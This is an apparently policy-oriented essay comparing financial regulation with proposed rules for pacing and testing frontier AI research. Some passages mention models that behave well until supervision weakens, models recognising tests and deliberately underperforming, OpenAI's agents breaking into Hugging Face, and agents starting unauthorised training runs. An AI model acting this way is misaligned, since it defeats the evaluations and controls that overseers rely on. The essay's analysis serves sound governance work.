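| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
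| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Top-tier models need 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so it fails both tests. The company must restrict the agent's network access and suspend the agent's write access to the code pipeline until an independent audit. The company can't add users or tools, and it must arrange an independent evaluation before the regulator reassesses the model.

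To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the company would need 1,373 more hours from its own team or 1,030 from the safety institute. If the institute had full access, 412 hours of its time would be enough. The company therefore has a reason to let independent testers look inside its models, which is one of the best features of the design.

All the thresholds are illustrative. Mehta wants requirements to rise in proportion to the danger, but the example only shows whether Model X passes each threshold. It has no equivalent of the 8.5% ratio used to calculate how much capital a bank should hold against its risk-weighted assets.

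ECAR also leaves out much of the effect of automating research. If Model X doubled the speed of the company's research, the model's reach would stay at 0.15, because reach includes only the systems and users the model could harm directly.

### Risk weights and gaming

In banking terms, C is the exposure and A × R is the risk weight, which for Model X is about 10% on the central estimates. The scheme is therefore closer to the risk-weighted requirements that banks learned to manipulate than to an unweighted leverage ratio. If Model X's company persuaded the regulator to lower the top of the range for reach from 0.25 to 0.19, ECAR would fall to 4.8 × 10^25 and the model would leave the top tier without having changed.

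Mehta considers gaming the scheme's most important structural weakness and borrows remedies from Basel. Under Basel, banks that use their own models can't reduce their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. For AI, Mehta proposes using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, publishing both the company's own score and the standard one, and requiring outside audits with penalties for false reports. A small minimum value for reach would stop a powerful model in a sealed environment from counting as harmless.

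These remedies would make manipulation harder, but standard tables are still risk weights, and whoever writes them has to know which features make a model dangerous. The Basel Committee added the leverage ratio because regulators had misjudged which assets were risky. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum requirement based on C alone, such as a fixed amount of independent testing for any model above a certain size. This minimum would share the leverage ratio's drawback, because a company would have less reason to seal a model if sealed and connected models faced the same requirement. It would therefore work best alongside Mehta's scores.

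In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph combines a total limit with risk weights. A regulator would cap the computing power available for the largest training runs and issue tradable permits, and companies with better safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of computing power. Christoph argues that a regulator could verify how much companies use because providers already meter and bill it. But the risk weights would again depend on judgement, and companies could split a large training run into smaller ones. Christoph acknowledges that bank regulators face the same trade-offs and thinks an imperfect price is better than none.

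### Requirements that tighten in a surge

The part of Mehta's scheme closest to a leverage limit is an industry-wide rule that would tighten requirements for all the leading companies when AI capability rises quickly and relax them when progress slows. A published Capability Surge Index would trigger these changes. The index would be based on how fast the leading companies' combined ECAR has recently grown, and would also take account of progress on standard tests of AI agents and any model that crosses a danger threshold the regulator announced in advance.

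Mehta modelled the index on the credit-to-GDP gap, which the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) recommends as a guide for bank regulators. Regulators divide the debts of households and non-financial firms by GDP and subtract the ratio's long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when it is 10 or more, and it rises in a straight line between those points. If private debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $400 million of risk-weighted assets would then need $5 million more capital.

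The gap is only a starting point, and regulators can set a different buffer if they explain why. Mehta wants the same arrangement for AI. But Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European regulators do not follow the guide when they set the buffer, which suggests that publishing an index does little to bind officials who are free to depart from it. Döme and Sigmund also calculate that if regulators had followed the guide before the crisis of 2007–2008, European banks would have had enough capital to cover the €240 billion of state support they received. That result partly reflects hindsight, because the Basel Committee designed the guide after the crisis.

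The Basel Committee chose the credit gap after testing it against past crises alongside other possible signals, such as bank profits and property prices. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the gap but still finds it a robust single warning sign across many countries and crises. Nobody can test a capability index against past crises, because there have been no comparable ones in AI. The Committee also preferred the gap to simple credit growth because growth rates fluctuate more. Mehta's index is a growth rate, and it covers so few companies that a single new model could change it a lot.

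Another flaw in the index is that it scores autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous system. Suppose four companies each have one model with a C of 100, an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 1, so their combined ECAR is 400. One company then makes its model twice as autonomous. That model becomes the new standard and still scores 1, but the other three drop to 0.5, and the total falls to 250. The main part of the index would suggest a slowdown just as one company made a large advance. The tests of AI agents might still reveal the jump, but measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would be a better solution.

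The two buffers also have different purposes. The Basel Committee mainly wants banks to have spare capital when a boom ends, so that they can absorb losses and keep lending. It regards any slowing of the boom as a side benefit. Mehta's aim is largely to slow the surge, because he wants to reduce the pressure to race. An AI regulator would also have nothing to release in an emergency, since past testing cannot cover damage the way capital can. It would probably have to tighten the requirements further.

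One advantage of the AI version is that companies can all suspend a risky deployment at once without making one another's systems more dangerous or falling behind. In the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, by contrast, funds had to sell when every lender tightened at once, which drove prices down.

Timing is harder because bank regulators announce buffer increases up to 12 months ahead, and in that time fully automated research might double the quality of AI software three times. Mehta therefore proposes measuring growth over periods of weeks to a few quarters, and tightening requirements immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies might then rush to pass a threshold before stricter rules arrive, or hide their progress. To discourage this, Mehta would make most increases gradual and punish false reports, which requires strong powers to inspect companies.

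### False assurance

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so an auditor can check one side of the balance sheet against the other. No such equation holds for AI capability, and a company can copy a model without giving anything up.

Banks' lenders and shareholders also constantly reassess the risk of dealing with them. AI companies may face more of this pressure in future. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in July 2026 but considering selling shares to the public within a year, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But share prices reflect expected profits, so they could rise when a company takes a risk that falls mainly on other people.

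AI capabilities can change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so AI supervisors have much less time to act. AI also has no lender of last resort. The Bank of England stabilized the gilt market in 2022, but no institution could similarly contain a misaligned model that had spread.

Mehta anticipates the objection that these differences are fatal to the proposal, because the scores are estimates that depend on other estimates, and their ratios and tiers could make AI companies look well regulated when nobody knows whether their systems are safe. Mehta replies that the scheme borrows the function of bank rules but not their form, and that the scores are tools for regulators to calibrate, and possibly disprove, in pilot exercises.

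This reply justifies a trial in which companies publish their scores and nobody treats a good score as proof of safety. It does not justify using the scores to decide which models may run, because the proposed exercises could not show that the scores were wrong. Participants would act out a theft, an attack on the training process or a sudden surge in capability, and Mehta would measure how quickly they responded and how well they shared information. This would test the reporting system, but to test the scores, researchers would need to know whether models with bad scores later caused more harm. Haldane and Madouros could check bank ratios against the failures that followed, but there are only a few AI companies and incidents to compare.

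The robustness score may also fail in the most dangerous case, when a model behaves well until supervision weakens. Mehta wants the score to help catch such a model, but the model would behave safely and consistently in the tests and get a high score. Mehta cites evidence that leading models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform in them, but uses this evidence to argue for independent testers, who could also be fooled.

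### Who would check the scores

Bank supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks, and one AI company has begun to do something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had received access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories.

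A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had promised such access and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The right to publish answers part of this criticism, because METR could report that a model like Model X had failed its tests. But METR could not suspend the model's access to the code pipeline. The SEC could withdraw the investment banks' lower haircuts, and its voluntary programme still failed, partly because firms could leave it.

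*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would give the checker legal backing. It proposes an industry-funded body like FINRA, supervised by a government agency, that could require expert red-teaming before a model's release. In the Lawfare version, Congress would require companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join. Industry funding would let the body pay market salaries, but each member company would also have a seat on its board. The paper's response to the worry about industry influence is that AI companies already lobby in private, and a formal body would bring this into the open. That is a reasonable argument for the body over private lobbying, but a weaker one for giving companies board seats. In July 2026 the US administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, but it was unclear what the watchdog would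 assess or who would pay for it.

### What could play the part of equity

Mehta's requirements raise the cost of a dangerous deployment, much as risk weights raise the cost of holding risky assets. They may make an accident less likely, but they could not pay for the damage the way a bank's equity can absorb its losses.

Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader, proposed in a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong that AI companies hold money in reserve against the risk that their models are misaligned. His illustrative reserve rates are percentages of the revenue from selling a model's output.

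| Model | Evidence of safety | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General, with audits | Standard tests and outside red-teaming | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous | Little or no proof, and reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

A company with $100 billion of such revenue, all from the riskiest kind of model, would hold up to $35 billion at the listed rates. If it could otherwise earn 10% on that money, the reserve would cost it $3.5 billion a year, which gives it some reason to build safer models. But a reserve based on sales would miss models that the company used only for its own research, which are the models Mehta's scheme starts with.

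One reader objected that people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods, which money can't compensate for. The reader also pointed out that AI companies don't lend to the economy as banks do. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but defended the proposal by arguing that money is tangible, that policymakers can control it, and that it is "probably the only stick they have to hand". But a regulator with legal powers could also restrict what a model may do, as in Mehta's example.

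Even for financial losses, the reserve could be far too small. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The $35 billion reserve would cover 28% of the Katrina damage and about 0.2% of the Covid-19 cost.

Insurance currently adds little protection. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money in its own insurance company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, estimates that private insurance markets could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. It treats AI catastrophes with larger losses as all but uninsurable.

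Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put money into a separate fund and receive 10% to 14% a year from an AI company. If a predefined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Five companies paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The bonds would also give each company's risk a market price, which Mehta says is missing. But that price would reflect only the losses that the fund covers, because investors would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $10 trillion.

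Friedman would make the whole industry liable. If a company caused more damage than it could pay for, the other leading AI companies would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more, which would give the companies a reason to watch one another. If five companies could each pay $50 billion, victims could recover up to $250 billion instead of $50 billion. In practice, victims might get less. According to AI Frontiers, such a disaster would also make shares in AI companies fall sharply, which could leave the other companies less able to pay.

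Only a government could go much further. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests in a footnote that governments could charge premiums, scaled to risk, for disasters that private insurers won't cover. The payouts would compensate victims but would come too late to stop the damage, unlike a central bank's loan in a panic.

For a harm like an epidemic, preparation is a better buffer than money, serving the role that equity serves for a bank. In the earlier example, a vaccine was ready six months before the dangerous capability arrived, and those six months could absorb a manufacturing delay before anyone was hurt. But this buffer depends on vaccine makers, hospitals and governments, and an AI company could use it up by reaching the capability sooner, without any change in its own accounts.

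## Proposals to pace automated AI research

Safety requirements like Mehta's would make a dangerous AI system more expensive to run, but a company that met them could still improve its systems as fast as it liked. Pacing would instead limit how fast automated AI research advances, without banning it. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make pacing possible. No US law limits the pace of AI research yet, and most of the proposals don't define how fast is too fast.

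### What the employees asked for

The short statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ..." (full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

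*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows that 1,134 people signed the statement on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. An early count found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates. Few employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed.

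The statement does not call for a slowdown now, and it specifies no threshold, mechanism or law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

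The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Some critics found the statement too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, welcomed it as progress but thought it played down the danger. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with Soares's version but thinks many people would not have signed it if it had included the word "stop". Other critics saw the statement as the first step towards international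 tyranny, or saw a commercial motive behind it.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators who sponsored the New York, California and Illinois laws called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework with independent verification immediately, without waiting for the federal government. The companies may need government help to do this. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, pointed out that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

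### What the designs would restrict

IFP considers "pacing" vague and proposes an if-then rule to make it more precise. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more users, building new applications, making its models safer, or helping society withstand new capabilities. Research under this rule might still advance much faster than it does today.

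For example, a hypothetical company might use 70 of its 100 units of computing power for automated capabilities research and 10 for safety research. If it moves 20 units from capabilities to safety, and the output of each grows with the square root of its computing power, capabilities research slows by 15% and safety research speeds up by 73%. The percentage change is larger for safety because it started with much less computing power.

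But capabilities research would return to its original pace in about three and a half months, according to the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, who use a feedback model for fully automated research. To maintain the slowdown, the company would have to keep moving resources for as long as the loop continued to accelerate.

Chan and colleagues list several options without choosing one:

- Limit how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period.
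- Let companies continue development or deployment only if they have adequate safety measures, such as close monitoring of their automated research.
- Supervise the data centres that run automated research, and prepare ways to pause specific workloads there.
- Require companies to test or run some research systems on isolated networks.

The limit on capability growth comes closest to restricting the amplifier. It would apply whether the gain came from more computing power, better algorithms or a larger automated workforce, just as a leverage limit applies whatever the borrower buys. It would be the hardest to administer, because someone would have to measure capability. Pausing workloads is more concrete, but a data centre can use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so its operator would need to know which jobs were research.

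An earlier paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate development. Among other things, staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems. The company should be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run, and it should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks.

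None of these safeguards specifies how fast research may go. But a company that followed the first one strictly could go no faster than its staff could understand the work, which might become a tight limit if AI did nearly all of it. It is hard to decide what counts as understanding. For example, a manager who reads an AI-written summary of AI-run experiments may believe that this meets the requirement.

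The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI could develop, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it on tools for verifying agreements to pace AI, international agreements against destabilising development, and how countries might deter one another from expanding automated research. These measures involve multiple states, whereas one country could start IFP's rule alone. After the July statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, became more optimistic that people would choose wisely, though he describes his probabilities as guesses.

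### What the law requires in late 2026

State AI laws in the United States mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. According to the text on CounselStack, its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's own use of a model, so a research agent used only inside the company is not exempt. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws.

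The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further, although signing it is voluntary. A company that signs commits not to proceed with a model that fails to meet criteria for acceptable risk. This could stop a particular model, but the company sets the criteria itself, and the code does not limit the pace of the industry.

Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They want regulators to learn what share of research AI contributes, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Under current disclosure laws, a company could automate most of its research without telling anyone how much faster that research was going.

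The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would create a power to stop research. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The larger developers would have to publish safety frameworks and pay for yearly audits. The largest, with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years, would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

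The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
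3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but only after a new written finding each time.

A suspension order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not escape it by having the model train a successor. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

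This power is better suited to dealing with an escaped agent than with a research programme that is going too fast. The bill defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Doubling the pace of research would not count, even if it left too little time to prepare for such an incident. Each order also applies to only one developer, so its competitors could carry on.

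The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require only disclosure, but it explicitly covers research automation. A company would have seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exclude most of today's automation, because companies instruct their agents to do the research. Governments could use the reports to respond to a danger, but generally could not use them to regulate the reporting company.

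A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress would have to reconcile the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

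None of these bills seems close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed that bill as introduced. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, Smith (2026) thought the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The FRONTIER Act would override part of that patchwork by barring states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

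### Which financial rules they resemble

| Proposal or law | What it would restrict | Closest financial rule |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, AI Incident Reporting Act | Nothing, since they require disclosure | None |
| EU code of practice | Models that fail the company's own risk criteria | Minimum capital requirement, set by the firm itself |
| IFP's thresholds | The riskiest automated research, through incentives | Buffer |
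| Limit on capability growth | How much capabilities rise in a period | Cap on borrowing |
| Safety conditions, including the 2025 safeguards | Research without the required safeguards | Minimum capital requirement |
| Pausing workloads, FRONTIER Act orders, AI Kill Switch Act | Specific jobs or models in an emergency | None |
| Agreements between companies or countries | Whatever the parties agree | Cap on borrowing, if they agree on a number |

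A limit on capability growth resembles the Federal Reserve's margin requirement, which applies only when an investor buys. A company that reached the limit would have to wait, but it could keep the capabilities it already had, so complying would not require anything like a forced sale.

IFP's rule resembles a buffer because it puts resources into defences that could absorb a later shock. However, companies would start building this buffer only after crossing a threshold, when the danger might already be close. IFP partly makes up for this by recommending that the government invest now in defences against cyberattacks and epidemics.

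The emergency powers resemble a supervisor's authority to close a failing bank and have no counterpart among the four kinds of rule. They have no effect until someone notices the danger. None of the proposals works like a collateral requirement. A bank can demand margin from a client because the two have a contract, but most people whom an AI accident would harm have no contract with the AI company.

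### Benefits, timing and government power

IFP accepts that slower AI progress could delay economic growth and new cures. It argues that limiting automated research need not slow innovation as a whole, because the same computing power could go to applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This answers only part of the objection, since a treatment that requires a more capable model to find would still arrive later.

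A slowdown in AI research could also hurt many people's savings. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. This risk makes governments reluctant to act, although investors would also lose heavily if an accident led to a sudden, badly planned ban.

Another objection is that action would be premature, because the evidence that AI progress has accelerated across the industry is weak. Before the Hugging Face breach, Mowshowitz thought it was too early for a compulsory slowdown and that the tools for one were poor. He still wanted governments to prepare, because diplomacy and technical work take time that may not be available later. IFP therefore favours measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing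 body. It also worries that unprepared politicians would respond to a scare with cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

These are good reasons to build the tools, but they don't settle when to use them. Some opponents fear that a government would use such tools for its own purposes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

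The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. Orders expire, the Secretary must publish the final ones, and a company can challenge a final order in court. But courts cannot review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company with a strong case might lose 45 days while its competitors move ahead.

The government has intervened even without such a law, however. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model, with few rules and little transparency. A law that required written reasons and set time limits could make abuse harder. But the FRONTIER Act's procedure is exclusive only when officials act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could still avoid it by giving a different reason.

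### Rivals and China

The most common objection is that a company or country that slows down will lose to one that does not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

A lead gives a country some room to slow down alone, but not much. If its best company is four months ahead of a foreign rival and halves its pace while the rival continues at full speed, the lead is gone in eight months. IFP wants to extend the American lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to gain time for managing the risks. The extra time helps only if companies use some of it for safety, and Mowshowitz doubts they would often be willing to give up their whole lead.

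Bessent's objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weaker against the July statement, whose signatories want international tools because they agree that nobody can slow down alone for long. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop briefly, at least after a serious accident. A longer slowdown would need an agreement and a way for each party to check that the others were keeping it.

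### Why a shared limit needs verification

Suppose two companies agree to slow down for twelve months. The table gives invented monthly benefits for one of them, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains more that month by racing. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 2 a month, although both would prefer 3. This prisoner's dilemma is why a voluntary promise is not enough, even if both companies sincerely want to slow down.

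The result can change if each company starts racing as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. A company that cheats in secret for d months gets 4 a month during those months and 2 a month afterwards, for a total of 24 + 2d. A company that keeps the agreement gets 36. A company therefore gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than six months.

If research is accelerating, a secret head start is worth more. If it is worth 6 a month instead of 4, cheating becomes worthwhile after only three months. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as research sped up. They would also have to convince the honest party that they can catch cheating, because that party gets nothing while its rival cheats. A company that doubts the inspectors may decide to race from the start.

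No established method exists for checking a limit on AI research. Mowshowitz points to research showing that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the operator reports enough information. An inspector could then rerun a random sample of a company's declared work and see whether the results matched, which would help catch false declarations.

An inspector who saw only declared sites would miss any data centre that the company had not declared, much as each of Archegos's banks could not see the positions it held through the others. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other side's cooperation. It also recommends that government and industry build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. Even with these measures, it would be hard to detect a better algorithm that researchers had found using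 little computing power.

Verification matters most between the United States and China because no common regulator could enforce an agreement between them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow more cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their September meeting.

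At that meeting, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). IFP wants them to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither agreement limits AI research.

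## What a limit on AI research automation would measure, and where it could be set

A leverage limit works because an auditor can calculate a bank's capital and exposure from its records. A limit on AI research automation would need a similar number, and there are at least four candidates:

- the pace at which AI capabilities grow
- the share of research that AI does without human review
- the computing power a company spends on automated research
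- research output relative to people's capacity to check it

The financial cases suggest four questions about each candidate limit. Can companies move the activity into a form the limit does not count, as Archegos did with swaps? Does the limit bind during rapid growth? Does reaching it force a sudden, harmful response? Who can relax it?

### The companies' thresholds

The three leading AI companies have all published thresholds for automated research. Crossing one calls for stronger safeguards but does not cap the pace.

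Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed by "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

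OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" (quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It reaches Critical if it produces a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

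Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is qualitative. A model crosses it if the company has used the model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these wordings and finds that the companies set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". Twofold and fivefold acceleration are round numbers that mark a large change, and neither company derived its number from an estimate of how much acceleration would be dangerous.

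### A common threshold of five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that fits all three wordings: a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. The fivefold rate comes from OpenAI, and they chose three months because that makes OpenAI's threshold match Anthropic's. A company gains an extra year of progress in a year if it moves at twice the normal pace. It gains the same extra year in three months at five times the pace, because each month brings four extra months of progress.

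The two thresholds match only in the total gained, and the common version ignores slower accelerations however long they last.

| Pace relative to trend | Duration | Extra progress | Crosses the common threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 months | 1 year | Yes |
| 2 times | 12 months | 1 year | No |
| 4 times | 24 months | 6 years | No |

The researchers intend it as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept, and companies could adopt stricter thresholds.

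They measure the pace with Epoch AI's capabilities index, dividing the rise in a company's score between two of its leading models, released at least three months apart, by the time between the releases. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, a pace of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline is the 16.4 points a year that Anthropic gained between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pace to Mythos was 2.66 times that baseline, well below five times.

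A different baseline could reverse this result. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and most of the baseline period falls after that acceleration. If Anthropic's progress before then was slower by the same factor, a baseline from that earlier period would be 8.6 points a year, and Mythos would be at 5.1 times the trend, just over the threshold. The proposal allows a baseline of either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone.

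### Why the number does not come from an estimate of harm

Bank regulators can use past losses to set a capital requirement. Anterola and colleagues attempt something similar for cyberattacks. They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Using largely illustrative assumptions, they calculate that public access to a model like Mythos would add about $68 billion. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of that added harm to bring it below $1 billion.

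For automated research, they consider such risk modelling "not currently feasible" because nothing like it has happened before. The five-times threshold therefore reflects what companies have already accepted and is no better founded than the companies' own numbers.

More generally, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best current methods for modelling AI risk. Methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for AI systems that can attempt almost any task.

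Some researchers doubt that any precise threshold would capture the danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers in 2026, and 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that those surveyed were sceptical about defining effective red lines for such research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

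A leverage ratio is also concrete. Borrowing magnifies losses by simple arithmetic, whatever causes them, so the ratio is informative even though it is little help in predicting what will cause the next crisis. No measure of research automation is linked so directly to harm, which is a good reason to use more than one.

### Limiting the pace of capability growth

A limit on capability growth would count gains from any source, but if it used release dates, a company could evade it by delaying a model's release while using the model for its own research. Under a limit of twice the trend, Anthropic could have made Mythos comply by releasing it about six weeks later. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date and might need an audit to find it.

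The measured pace rises during rapid growth, but with a delay, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model existed. The model's own contribution to research shows up only in its successors' scores. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because if it followed recent progress, each acceleration would raise it and make the next one look normal.

A company that reached the limit would only have to wait, so any sudden change would come when the wait ended. If it continued its research in the meantime, it could introduce all the accumulated improvements at once.

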